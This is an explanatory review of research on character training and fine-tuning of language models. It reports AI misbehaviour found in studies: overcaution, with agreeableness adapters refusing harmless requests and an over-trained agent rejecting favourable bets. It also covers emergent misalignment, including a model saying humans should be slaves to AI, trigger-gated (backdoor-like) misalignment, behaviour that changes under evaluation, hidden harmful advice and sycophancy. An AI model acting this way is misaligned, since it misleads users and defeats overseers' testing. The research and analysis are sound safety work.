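The method starts with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions. Most describe a manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. Others describe values, such as those of a loving assistant, one devoted to human flourishing, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone. The researchers trained every persona into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

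The next step is DPO, which needs a chosen and a rejected reply to each prompt. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen replies. Its system prompt contains the constitution and an instruction to express these traits without disclosing them. The researchers also write the opening of its private reasoning, so that it considers its traits before answering. The rejected reply is the ordinary response of the student, the model being trained, to the same prompt. The training data leave out the system prompt and the reasoning, so the student learns to answer in character from the user's message alone.

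In the last step, called introspection, the partly trained student writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as a biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in the system prompt while the student writes these 12,000 transcripts. Maiya and colleagues then remove the constitution, fine-tune the student on the transcripts, and merge the resulting adapter with the DPO adapter. Both adapters have rank 64.

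This last step directly trains the model to describe itself. A high questionnaire score afterwards would partly reflect that training, so it would be weak evidence of a trait. Maiya and colleagues avoid questionnaires altogether, citing Han and colleagues, among others, on how poorly models' self-reports match their behaviour.

### What the tests measure

Their main alternative is a revealed-preference test, which infers what a model favours from how it acts. The system prompt names two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model answers an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait the answer shows. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the researchers calculate an Elo score R for each trait, as chess federations do for players. In the usual version, trait a beats trait b with probability

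1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores also spread out, which means the models chose more decisively. One constitution can therefore bring three different models to much the same preferences. But the correlation is calculated across traits, not individuals, and it does not show whether a model that chooses a loving manner also acts lovingly in a task that never mentions manner.

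Maiya and colleagues also found that traits opposed to the constitution scored lower after training, and conclude that the models had learned the constitution's intent as well as its wording. Some scores had to fall, because Elo scoring measures traits relative to each other, but which traits fell is informative. Arrogance, for example, fell under both the loving and the flourishing constitutions, although these describe only desired behaviour.

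Another test checks whether the persona survives an instruction to drop it. The researchers added one of eight requests to each user message, such as to stop role-playing or to respond in a neutral tone. A small classifier, trained on normal replies, then had to identify which of the eleven personas had produced each answer. Its score is the average over personas of

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

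For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, and recall is the share of that model's answers that the classifier labelled sarcastic. Random guessing would give about 0.09.

Character-trained models remained the most recognisable on average. Prompted personas often reverted to the default assistant, and steered ones held up well in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. This shows that training changes the default character, but less clearly that trained traits are deeper. When asked for a neutral tone, a prompted model that drops its sarcasm is following the latest instruction, which a trained model that stays sarcastic fails to do.

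A persistence test avoids this problem. The original, untrained model writes the first reply, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The table gives the classifier's F1 for that second reply. It also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air preferred the fully trained model's text for its fluency, which Maiya and colleagues call coherence.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
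|---|---|---|---|
| Second-reply F1, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second-reply F1, DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Preferred to the prompted model | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Preferred to the steered model | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Preferred to the DPO-only model | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The persona thus persists after one out-of-character reply in the context. The fluency figures are harder to trust, because the judge is the same model that wrote the chosen replies and may favour text like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity in their model-based judgements.

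None of these tests measures whether a trait correlates with performance on independent behavioural tasks. The closest is a check for lost ability. After training on the misaligned constitution, Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while the version trained on the loving constitution scored 65.3%. The test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so style cannot explain the drop. However, the misaligned constitution calls for subtly wrong information, and many training replies contained it. Qwen's score on the same test barely changed, from 74.1% to 73.5%, but its score on a set of questions about common misconceptions fell by 19 points.

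Character also fades when the model works as an agent. The 2026 blog post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of the released personas on tasks that ended in sending an email. The same classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies but 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies. One commenter suggested that models may suppress their character in any email, with or without an agent task. A sarcastic assistant that writes a plain business email is arguably behaving sensibly, so the result would be more worrying for a trait such as honesty than for a style.

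### What introspection adds

The introspection step improved the second-reply scores and fluency. It also helped in the emails, where DPO alone gave an F1 of only 0.18 to 0.26. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the model fills in details of the character that the constitution left out. However, some transcripts mainly restate the constitution. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote a biography listing its "eight guiding principles". The step also adds about 8 million tokens of training, some of it on long conversations, so the gains might have come without any reflection on character.

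*Personality in weight space*, an unpublished project from September 2026, helps to separate these explanations. It adapted the recipe to train 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, each for one adjective. The weight changes from the introspection step shared a direction that accounted for 15% of the squared size of the average change. Adding a large amount of that direction to the original model turned advice addressed to "you" into first-person narration by a character.

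The project then ran introspection five times with a constitution for an assistant that has no distinctive personality. These adapters had a cosine of 0.30 with the shared direction, 78% of the trait adapters' 0.39. Much of what introspection teaches a model is therefore to talk about itself, whatever the trait.

That common lesson does not explain why the step makes traits stronger. For 15 traits, a blind judge scored answers from four versions of the model:

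| Version | Average shift in the judged trait |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 22.3 |
| DPO plus the shared direction, at half its normal strength | 22.4 |
| DPO plus the shared direction, at 1.28 times its normal strength | 24.5 |
| Full persona | 30.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the part of the weight change that differs between traits. Introspection helped on average, but it strengthened only 11 of the 15 traits. These results again come from judgements of written answers, so they suggest that introspection strengthens the expression of a character, but not that it connects the character's words to its choices.

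### Can a student be more coherent than its teacher?

All these methods start from a prompted model, and prompted personas change a model's self-descriptions more reliably than its decisions. If the teacher model describes itself as cautious but makes risky choices, a student model that imitates it accurately should learn to do the same. By this argument, character training can make a persona more permanent but not more coherent.

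One training method makes the argument exact. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used on-policy distillation, in which the student π answers a prompt x without seeing the constitution c. A frozen copy of the original model, π₀, has the constitution in its prompt and scores the student's answer y. Training minimises the average, over the student's own answers, of

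log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | c, x).

This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the student, without seeing the teacher's prompt, gives every answer to the training prompts the same probability as the teacher does.

The argument does not cover other prompts, where a student may do better or worse than its teacher. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with an attitude to risk that has a precise definition. Their constitutions describe an agent that values a gain of x dollars at

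u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

For this agent, a sure $40 has a utility of −0.670 and a coin flip for $100 has an expected utility of ½(−e^(−1)) + ½(−1) = −0.684, so the agent takes the $40. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. Because the target specifies how risk-averse the agent should be, a test can detect too much caution as well as too little.

The researchers trained adapters on four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The training prompts described open-ended decisions rather than menus of numerical gambles. On a benchmark made of such menus, the Gemma students roughly matched their prompted teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format, for instance by placing the decision inside a larger document or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best student on each Qwen model beat its teacher,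 making the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the menus did so 46% to 57% of the time.

This is the best evidence that a student can apply a trait more consistently than the prompt it learned from. A likely reason is that the prompted model does not always treat the constitution as relevant to an unfamiliar task, much as Yang and colleagues' models needed a reminder of their persona before a decision. But each winning student was the best of twelve trained on different versions of the constitution, and this selection inflates the result. The larger Gemma student also overshot the trait and became too cautious. It stopped calculating and turned down favourable bets in every item of a test set where the choices were close to the point of indifference.

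Where distillation worked, the models' stated attitudes changed along with their choices. They agreed more with risk-averse statements and less with risk-seeking ones. These are only shifts in averages. A better test would be to correlate stated attitudes with choices across the twelve students on each model, though the correlation would be rough.

DPO weakens the argument in another way, because it does not simply imitate. Let T(y) be the probability that the teacher gives reply y, and S(y) the probability that the untrained student does. With unlimited data and training, the DPO loss on its own is smallest when

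π(y) ∝ S(y) × [T(y)/S(y)]^(1/β).

At β = 1 the student would copy the teacher. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose only two replies are possible, and the teacher picks the sarcastic one 60% of the time and the untrained student 40%. The fully trained student would pick it more than 99.9% of the time. In practice training stops far short, and the researchers add penalties that limit the change, but DPO still tends to exaggerate whatever distinguishes the teacher from the student.

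Exaggeration can turn a prompt's weak effect on behaviour into a strong one. It cannot help where the prompt has no effect, because T(y)/S(y) is then 1 for every reply. It also exaggerates differences unrelated to the persona. In Open Character Training, the teacher, GLM, and the student are different models, so the student learns GLM's habits along with the sarcasm.

Developers can also improve on the teacher by discarding its out-of-character answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers had a 20-billion-parameter model answer questions with a constitution in its prompt. They kept only the answers whose text and reasoning both fitted the constitution, and trained the model on those with the constitution removed from the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the student's answers against the constitution. If a prompted model acts in character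 70% of the time, a perfect filter gives the student only in-character examples. The filter has to check conduct, because one that checks only for cautious language would keep a reckless choice with a cautious explanation.

So the argument holds for plain imitation on familiar prompts, but not for character training in general. In the adjective project, DPO adapters still fell short of the prompts they came from. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft report, compares how far adapters and prompts move Qwen's activations along a trait's direction. The adapter alone moves them 0.70 times as far as the constitution in the prompt does, and the two together move them 1.18 times as far. Combining an adapter with a prompt may therefore produce a stronger trait than either alone, although these figures measure activations, not behaviour.

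### Scaling and adding traits

Open Character Training produces whole characters, which are hard to compare. *Persona Cartography* (2026) adapted the recipe to single traits. It trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five, on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The teacher wrote both the chosen and the rejected replies, which removes most of the difference between the teacher's habits and the student's from the training pairs.

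In Llama 3.1 8B, the most fully tested model, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other trait. This held for both the model's answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire and its written replies, which another model scored. On average, then, how the model described itself and how it wrote shifted in the same direction, as also happens with many prompted personas.

Adapters have a practical advantage over prompts, in that a developer can do arithmetic with them. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the weight changes for two traits, the combined model uses

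W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strengths. A scale of 0.5 roughly halves the trait, and a negative scale reverses it. Adding a conscientiousness suppressor to an extraversion amplifier gave a model with nearly the same conscientiousness as the suppressor alone and nearly the same extraversion as the amplifier alone. An earlier paper, *Personality Vector* (2025), had also scaled and combined traits by merging weights, and found that the changes worked when transferred to other fine-tuned models.

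This can be expected for small changes, because a score that varies smoothly with the weights changes by about s₁g₁ + s₂g₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the adapters' strengths and g₁ and g₂ are the effects of each adapter alone per unit of strength. The leading error terms involve s₁², s₂² and s₁s₂, so they grow quickly with strength. In Llama, combinations of five adapters usually did little harm to general knowledge up to a total scale of about 2, and became riskier beyond that.

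Studies disagree about how well the traits add up. The abstract of *Persona Cartography* describes the combinations as approximately additive. In ten mixtures tested by the adjective project, the typical error was 53% of the predicted change, about two and a half times the noise in the judge's scores. *Personality in weight space* reports that traits combined well when they reinforced each other but not when they opposed each other. That project used one small model and combined directions calculated from many adapters, so the two results may both be right for their own set-ups.

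The traits also persisted when the researchers reduced the rank-64 adapters to rank one. A rank-one adapter is close to steering with an adjustable strength, so producing a Big Five trait, at least as these tests measure it, seems to require little more than that.

### Traits over a conversation and under pressure

*Persona Cartography* tracked openness over 15-turn conversations with Llama. A system prompt lowered the score at first, but it drifted back to its usual level. The adapter kept it low throughout, as did activation capping, a steering method covered in a later section. This would be consistent with a prompt, unlike changed weights, losing influence as the conversation grows. However, the test used 20 conversations for each method, and the researchers had not matched the methods for initial strength, so the score might not have drifted back under a stronger prompt.

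They also tested behaviour that the questionnaire does not cover. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when given unsolvable puzzles. In one run it wrote that it was tired and begged for the nightmare to stop. Over eight turns, the adapter that raises neuroticism made its replies more frustrated, and the one that lowers neuroticism made them calmer. Reversing the sign of either adapter roughly reproduced the effect of the other.

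This is better evidence of a general trait than another personality questionnaire, because the task is to solve a puzzle. But the judge scored how frustrated the text sounded. A test of behaviour would measure whether the neurotic version gives up sooner or cheats.

### The control adapter

*Persona Cartography* also trained a control adapter, using the same pipeline and a constitution that instructs the model not to vary on any of the Big Five. This adapter should have had little effect, but it changed frustration noticeably and apologies even more. Llama should not apologise when a user wrongly accuses it of a mistake. The control adapter changed how often it apologised in these cases almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

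Given the control, most of the effect could come from the pipeline. Without it, the result would have looked like clear evidence that training for agreeableness affects a sycophantic behaviour that the constitution never mentions. One possible explanation is that the pipeline teaches models to talk about themselves, as the adjective project's trait-free adapters also learned to do. Another is that no constitution is neutral. That project's control described an assistant that was neither warm nor cold and stayed the same under pressure, and of the adapters for the 134 adjectives, "unemotional" was the nearest to all five control runs.

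A comparison of opposite adapters avoids the need for a perfectly neutral one. Suppose that the pipeline shifts a behaviour by p, and that raising or lowering the trait adds or subtracts t:

change with amplifier = p + t,
change with suppressor = p − t.

Half the difference between the two changes is t, and their average is p. This calculation assumes that the two adapters are equally strong, which is often untrue, but it uses adapters the researchers already have. Comparing one trained persona only with the original model can't separate p from t, and most comparisons in Open Character Training are of this kind. Dhoot and colleagues did better by including constitutions for risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents, and one for the keeper of a small-town mineral museum.

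### Agreeableness and harmful requests

*Persona Cartography* also reports that lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. These results are awkward because one might expect a more agreeable model to give in more often.

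The researchers point out that their constitution defined agreeableness to include trust, compliance, altruism and concern for others. Compliance and altruism conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous, because helping the user could harm other people. The adapter may have strengthened both tendencies, with altruism having the stronger effect in this case.

If so, the model may be quite coherent, and the label "agreeable" may be too vague to predict what it does. Alternatively, low agreeableness may have weakened the model's safety training generally, by making the assistant less like the character that developers had trained to refuse. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by training separate adapters for compliance and altruism. If the first explanation is right, the two adapters should push harmful compliance in opposite directions.

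Either way, a researcher could easily claim coherence after the fact, by reading more refusals as altruism or fewer as compliance and taking either as evidence that the adapter worked. A fair test requires researchers to state the expected direction in advance. The practical lesson for developers is to test adapters in combination, because adding a conscientiousness amplifier to the agreeableness one reduced successful jailbreaks with little increase in refusals of harmless requests.

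### Traits drawn from the model's own conversations

The trouble with agreeableness may be that psychologists defined it for people. The same team therefore looked for dimensions that describe a chat model better. They generated 2,500 conversations between Llama and a simulated user, combining 25 types of user with 100 scenarios. After each conversation they asked 72 questions, each with a choice between two descriptions.

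They then applied factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together and explains each group by one underlying score. The four factors were tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what the model claims to know). Answers within each factor were acceptably consistent, with Cronbach's alpha between .72 and .87. The factors partly reappeared in other models and when a Qwen model answered the questions about Llama's conversations.

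These factors describe differences between conversations, not between models or adapters. Llama may show more initiative with a passive user than with a bossy one, and factor analysis would then find an initiative factor even if Llama had no lasting level of initiative. Llama also answered the questions with the conversation still in its context, so its answers are closer to a review of that conversation than to a separate self-report.

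The team then trained adapters to amplify and suppress initiative. The amplifier raised initiative, while the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect. Both adapters lowered epistemic caution. A dimension that varies naturally between conversations can therefore be trained, but training isolated initiative no better than it isolated the Big Five traits.

### Self-report and behaviour across 100 adapters

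Most of the evidence from adapters so far is about averages. *Personality in weight space* includes a within-model correlation across many adapters, which is the comparison needed to answer the question. For 100 of the paper's adjectives, ten for each end of each Big Five trait, the adapted model filled in the Big Five Inventory and separately answered 24 open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers to the prompts without being told which adapter had produced them.

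| Trait | Correlation between self-report and judged answers |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 |
| Conscientiousness | .32 |
| Emotional stability (neuroticism reversed) | .23 |
| Openness | .04 |
| Agreeableness | −.15 |

The correlation for extraversion, with a 95% interval of about .22 to .56, is respectable by human standards, since averaging over 24 acts would raise a human correlation of .20 with single acts to about the same level. But the adapters had an easier test than people would, because the training aimed half of each trait's adapters at one extreme and half at the other. Given such large intended differences, the near-zero correlations for openness and agreeableness are a poor result.

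The questionnaire is part of the problem. The unadapted model was biased toward agreement, averaging 4.64 out of 5 on ordinary items and 2.88 on reversed ones, where a consistent respondent would have scored about 1.4. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* reports that an adapter's general tendency to agree alone predicted its neuroticism score at .72. Sühr and colleagues warned about this failure of measurement invariance, which here occurs between versions of one model. Introspection training, in which the model practises describing itself, moved self-reports only slightly further in the trained direction.

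A questionnaire built from concrete scenarios separated the adapters for opposite ends of all five traits, while the Big Five Inventory did so for only two. Its agreeableness score also correlated at .82 with a measure of warmth calculated from the adapters' weights. This links the questionnaire answers to what training changed in the weights, but not to the models' behaviour. The behavioural measure also needs concrete scenarios, because a lively writing style could raise the judge's extraversion score without changing any of the model's decisions.

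## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Researchers mostly test trained characters on material that resembles the training data, such as written replies scored for tone. Other experiments train a model on one narrow behaviour and then look for changes in other behaviours absent from the training data. If these appear, training must have linked the behaviours somehow, so these experiments are the best indirect evidence that fine-tuning can produce something like a trait.

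### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, in work released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to the training, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with human interests) about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said, for example, that humans should be slaves to AI. It also sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

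The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Nature Asia, it "remains unclear" how the behaviour spreads from task to task.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that, in a control experiment, the broad misalignment disappears if the user's prompt in each training example openly asks for insecure code. The model is still trained to write the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The misalignment depends on the model writing flawed code for users who did not ask for it.

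The effect also depends on the prompt. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger, and these models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would see an ordinary assistant in both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and would miss the misaligned behaviour. Misaligned answers are also more common when a question asks for a reply in a format that resembles the training data.

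### Selection among characters

Marks and colleagues explain these results with their persona selection model. To predict human text, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. On this account, later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply y to a prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y.

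Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(k | x, y) ∝ P(k) × P(y | x, k),

where k is a possible character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest Assistant starts out 1,000 times as probable as a malicious one. When nobody has asked for a flaw, the malicious character writes insecure code in half of its replies, and the honest one does so by mistake in a twentieth. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, and three examples make the two characters equally probable. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it equally often and the odds stay where they were.

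The same reasoning covers some stranger cases. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. The two are connected because a writer who uses the old bird names probably lived when the country had fewer states.

If the account is right, training a model on a few of a character's acts would also teach it the rest of that character, including acts that no developer thought of. This would help make the model's traits coherent. But the model would learn the character as it appears in text, which may be inconsistent. Villains in novels, for example, often describe themselves as kind. A model that had taken on such a character might lie on a questionnaire, and its self-report would then disagree with its behaviour because the training had worked.

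The account also explains results more easily than it predicts them. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about this research, reports that AI safety experts who took a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. Once a surprising result is known, someone can nearly always think of a character that fits it. The account would be more convincing if researchers named the character first and then predicted which untested behaviours would change and which would not.

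Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Models make errors that no human character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. The researchers attribute such errors to the model trying but failing to portray a plausible character. They leave open whether the underlying network also has goals that no character accounts for.

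### What a rate of 20% means

Taken literally, the Bayesian calculation predicts more misalignment than was observed. A hundred examples of insecure code should make a malicious character almost certain, yet about 80% of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Gradient training is not exact Bayesian updating, and more than two characters could explain the examples. Marks and colleagues point out, in a related case, that wrong answers to medical questions fit a sarcastic character as well as a malicious one. A careless programmer would also write insecure code without meaning harm.

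The fine-tuned model may therefore play different characters in different conversations. Suppose it plays a malicious character in 20% of conversations and an honest one in the rest, and that each is perfectly coherent. Two questions would both get hostile answers 20% of the time if asked in the same conversation, but only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if asked in separate ones, because the answers would then be independent. A test that measured self-report and behaviour in separate conversations would find no correlation between them across repeated runs of this model, even though both characters behave exactly as they say they do.

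The correlation would reappear across fine-tuned models that were malicious in different proportions of conversations, because a model that was malicious in 40% of them would score worse on every test than one that was malicious in 10%. This is another reason to compare many adapters, averaging each one's scores over many conversations, instead of studying repeated runs of one adapter.

A model that always answers the same fifth of the questions badly, and no others, would also have a rate of 20%, so an average over questions cannot distinguish it from the mixture. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" across questions, so at least part of the variation is between questions.

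They also found that the unevenness is partly predictable from the activations each question produces in the model before the narrow fine-tuning, which can predict how aligned the answer will be afterwards. They saw tentative signs that scores before and after fine-tuning correlate positively across questions. Some questions thus seem prone to bad answers, and this tendency becomes visible through fine-tuning more than it is created by it. As with digital twins, a study would have to subtract each question's average before testing whether one fine-tuned model is consistently worse than another.

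### A shared internal direction

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks and colleagues report that Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) used one on GPT-4o and found several features that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this feature to the activations made the model more misaligned, and subtracting it made the model less misaligned.

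This is stronger evidence than the changed answers alone because the researchers intervened on the feature instead of only observing it. It also fits the persona account, since the feature has a meaning in text unrelated to insecure code. The persona vector studies, covered in the next section, found similar directions for traits such as sycophancy. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the original training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will mostly find features that support the account.

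According to Intelligibberish, researchers found that different fine-tuning runs converged on the same representation of general misalignment. This general solution fit the training data better, with a lower loss, than a narrow one that confined the bad behaviour to its own subject. It also held up better when the researchers disturbed it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also compared how fine-tuning shifts activations on training prompts and on unrelated test questions, and found moderate to high overlap. Much of the shift is therefore the same for a question about philosophy as for a request for code, as it would be with a constant steering vector.

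### Models that describe what they learned to do

Fine-tuning can change how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices in which the preferred option was the riskier one. The models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data did not name or describe the trait and contained no self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) calls this ability behavioural self-awareness.

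This tests agreement between self-report and behaviour more directly than anything in character training. A prompted model can read its own description in the context, and Open Character Training has its models practise writing about themselves. A model trained only on choices has neither source, so its self-report must come from whatever the training changed in the weights.

That change can be very small. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* shows that a single rank-one adapter is enough to induce self-awareness, and that a single steering vector can recover the full behavioural effect. A single direction, processed by the rest of the network, is therefore enough to make the model both show the behaviour and describe it correctly.

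This looks like the common cause that was missing from most prompted personas, but it might be shallow. A direction that makes all risk-related words more probable would favour the gamble in a list of options and the word "bold" in a self-description. The model's answers would then be consistent wherever risk-related words appear, but it might act like the default assistant elsewhere. Tasks that involve risk without mentioning it, such as deleting files before making a backup, would test whether the cause is shallow.

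A stricter comparison would include only models that learned to take risks. If a common disposition produces both scores, the models that take the most risks should also rate themselves as the most risk-seeking.

Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can also produce that behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that the model adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

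Descriptions in the training data can therefore change a model's behaviour, although descriptions in the prompt often do not. But a rule such as answering in German is much more specific than a description such as "agreeable".

### Warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

Of the experiments that change a model's weights, warmth training comes closest to repeating Han and colleagues' agreeableness experiment. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), later published in *Nature* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models to give warmer and more empathetic answers. The preprint's instructions for making replies warmer ask for caring language, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend. They forbid changes to the facts, allow only minimal additions and rule out emojis and most greetings.

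After the training, the models were less accurate and more sycophantic. The rewritten replies were meant to be as accurate as the originals, so the models should not have learned the errors directly from them. The persona account can readily explain this, since people who badly want to comfort someone are less likely to contradict them.

Training for warmth made models more sycophantic, unlike the agreeable prompt, as one would expect if changing a model's weights can affect behaviour that a description in the prompt does not. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differed. The rewriting instructions also ask for the user's feelings to be acknowledged and validated, which is close to agreeing with the user's beliefs. Sycophancy is therefore much more closely related to warmth training than endorsing slavery is to training on insecure code.

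A fall in accuracy is also harder to attribute to a trait than a rise in sycophancy is, because any fine-tuning can have side effects, as the control adapter in *Persona Cartography* did. Training on the same replies rewritten in a cold tone separates the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

A coherent trait may include behaviour that the developer doesn't want. If warmth and deference go together in the training text, a developer who wants only the warmth has to train against the connection, for example with affectionate replies that still tell users when they are wrong.

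### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Insecure code and warm replies have at least some visible connection to the behaviour that follows. Cloud and colleagues, in a 2025 study that *Nature* published in 2026, found that traits can also spread through data with no visible connection to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model with a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" continues sequences of numbers, and a student model trains on the numbers alone. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, in replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

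Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

A short calculation shows how it can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher slightly different weights θ₀ + Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

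δ = η JᵀJ Δ,

and therefore

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the two models differ on number sequences at all, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves it towards the teacher, and may move it towards the teacher's preference for cats. The calculation assumes a teacher with altered weights, so it applies to a prompted teacher only to the extent that a prompt acts like a small change in weights. It also does not guarantee that the part of Δ that affects the preference for cats will move.

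These results complicate the persona account. A person could not recognise a number such as 778 as evidence that its author loves cats. Two behaviours can become linked because they depend on the same weights, even if no character would naturally show both. A model whose behaviour changes on several tests after fine-tuning has therefore not necessarily acquired a trait in the psychological sense.

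The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapters. This is somewhat plausible because a low-rank adapter has to fit everything it learns into a few directions, and unrelated behaviours may end up sharing one. If so, adapters might spread traits more widely than full fine-tuning does, and some of the apparent coherence would be a by-product of their small size. The study focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results are harder to attribute to either method.

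### Training good behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can spread as bad behaviour does. They described fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm, and had a model generate difficult conversations that call for these traits. The conversations cover twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots made brighter within 50 minutes, which would require updating the robots' software while most of them are working. A good response would be to find a workaround, or to update a few idle robots with a way to undo the change.

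These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data only. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the score of the model trained on the conversations rose to 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model. It also did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests, which covered areas including deception, cheating on coding tasks and mental health. Its average advantage across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

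Another version, trained only on beneficial conversations about health, improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. A version trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests, so overlap in subject matter can't explain the gains. The model trained on all the fields also deteriorated less when later fine-tuned to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which suggests that the gains partly persist through harmful fine-tuning.

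However, the 44 improvements are weaker evidence of coherence because they are an average shift in a single trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide a better measure in a preliminary analysis of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Across those models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of .107. This is above the −.02 to .03 expected by chance, but far below the .30 that Zhao and colleagues require for a behavioural trait.

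By the Spearman–Brown formula, tests that correlate at .107 still add up to a usable measure. An average of fifty of them would have a reliability of

50 × .107 / (1 + 49 × .107) = .86.

A broad set of tests could thus rank models quite dependably on general good behaviour, but a model's honesty score would be almost no help in predicting whether it cheats on code. Some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than the average pair. The overall score on the beneficial traits correlated at .84 with a test of deception and at .85 with one of factual accuracy.

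These correlations are across models, and newer models in the series differ from older ones in ability as well as character. To look for the same correlations within one model, researchers could train many adapters on different mixtures of beneficial conversations and check whether those that improve most on one test also improve most on the others.

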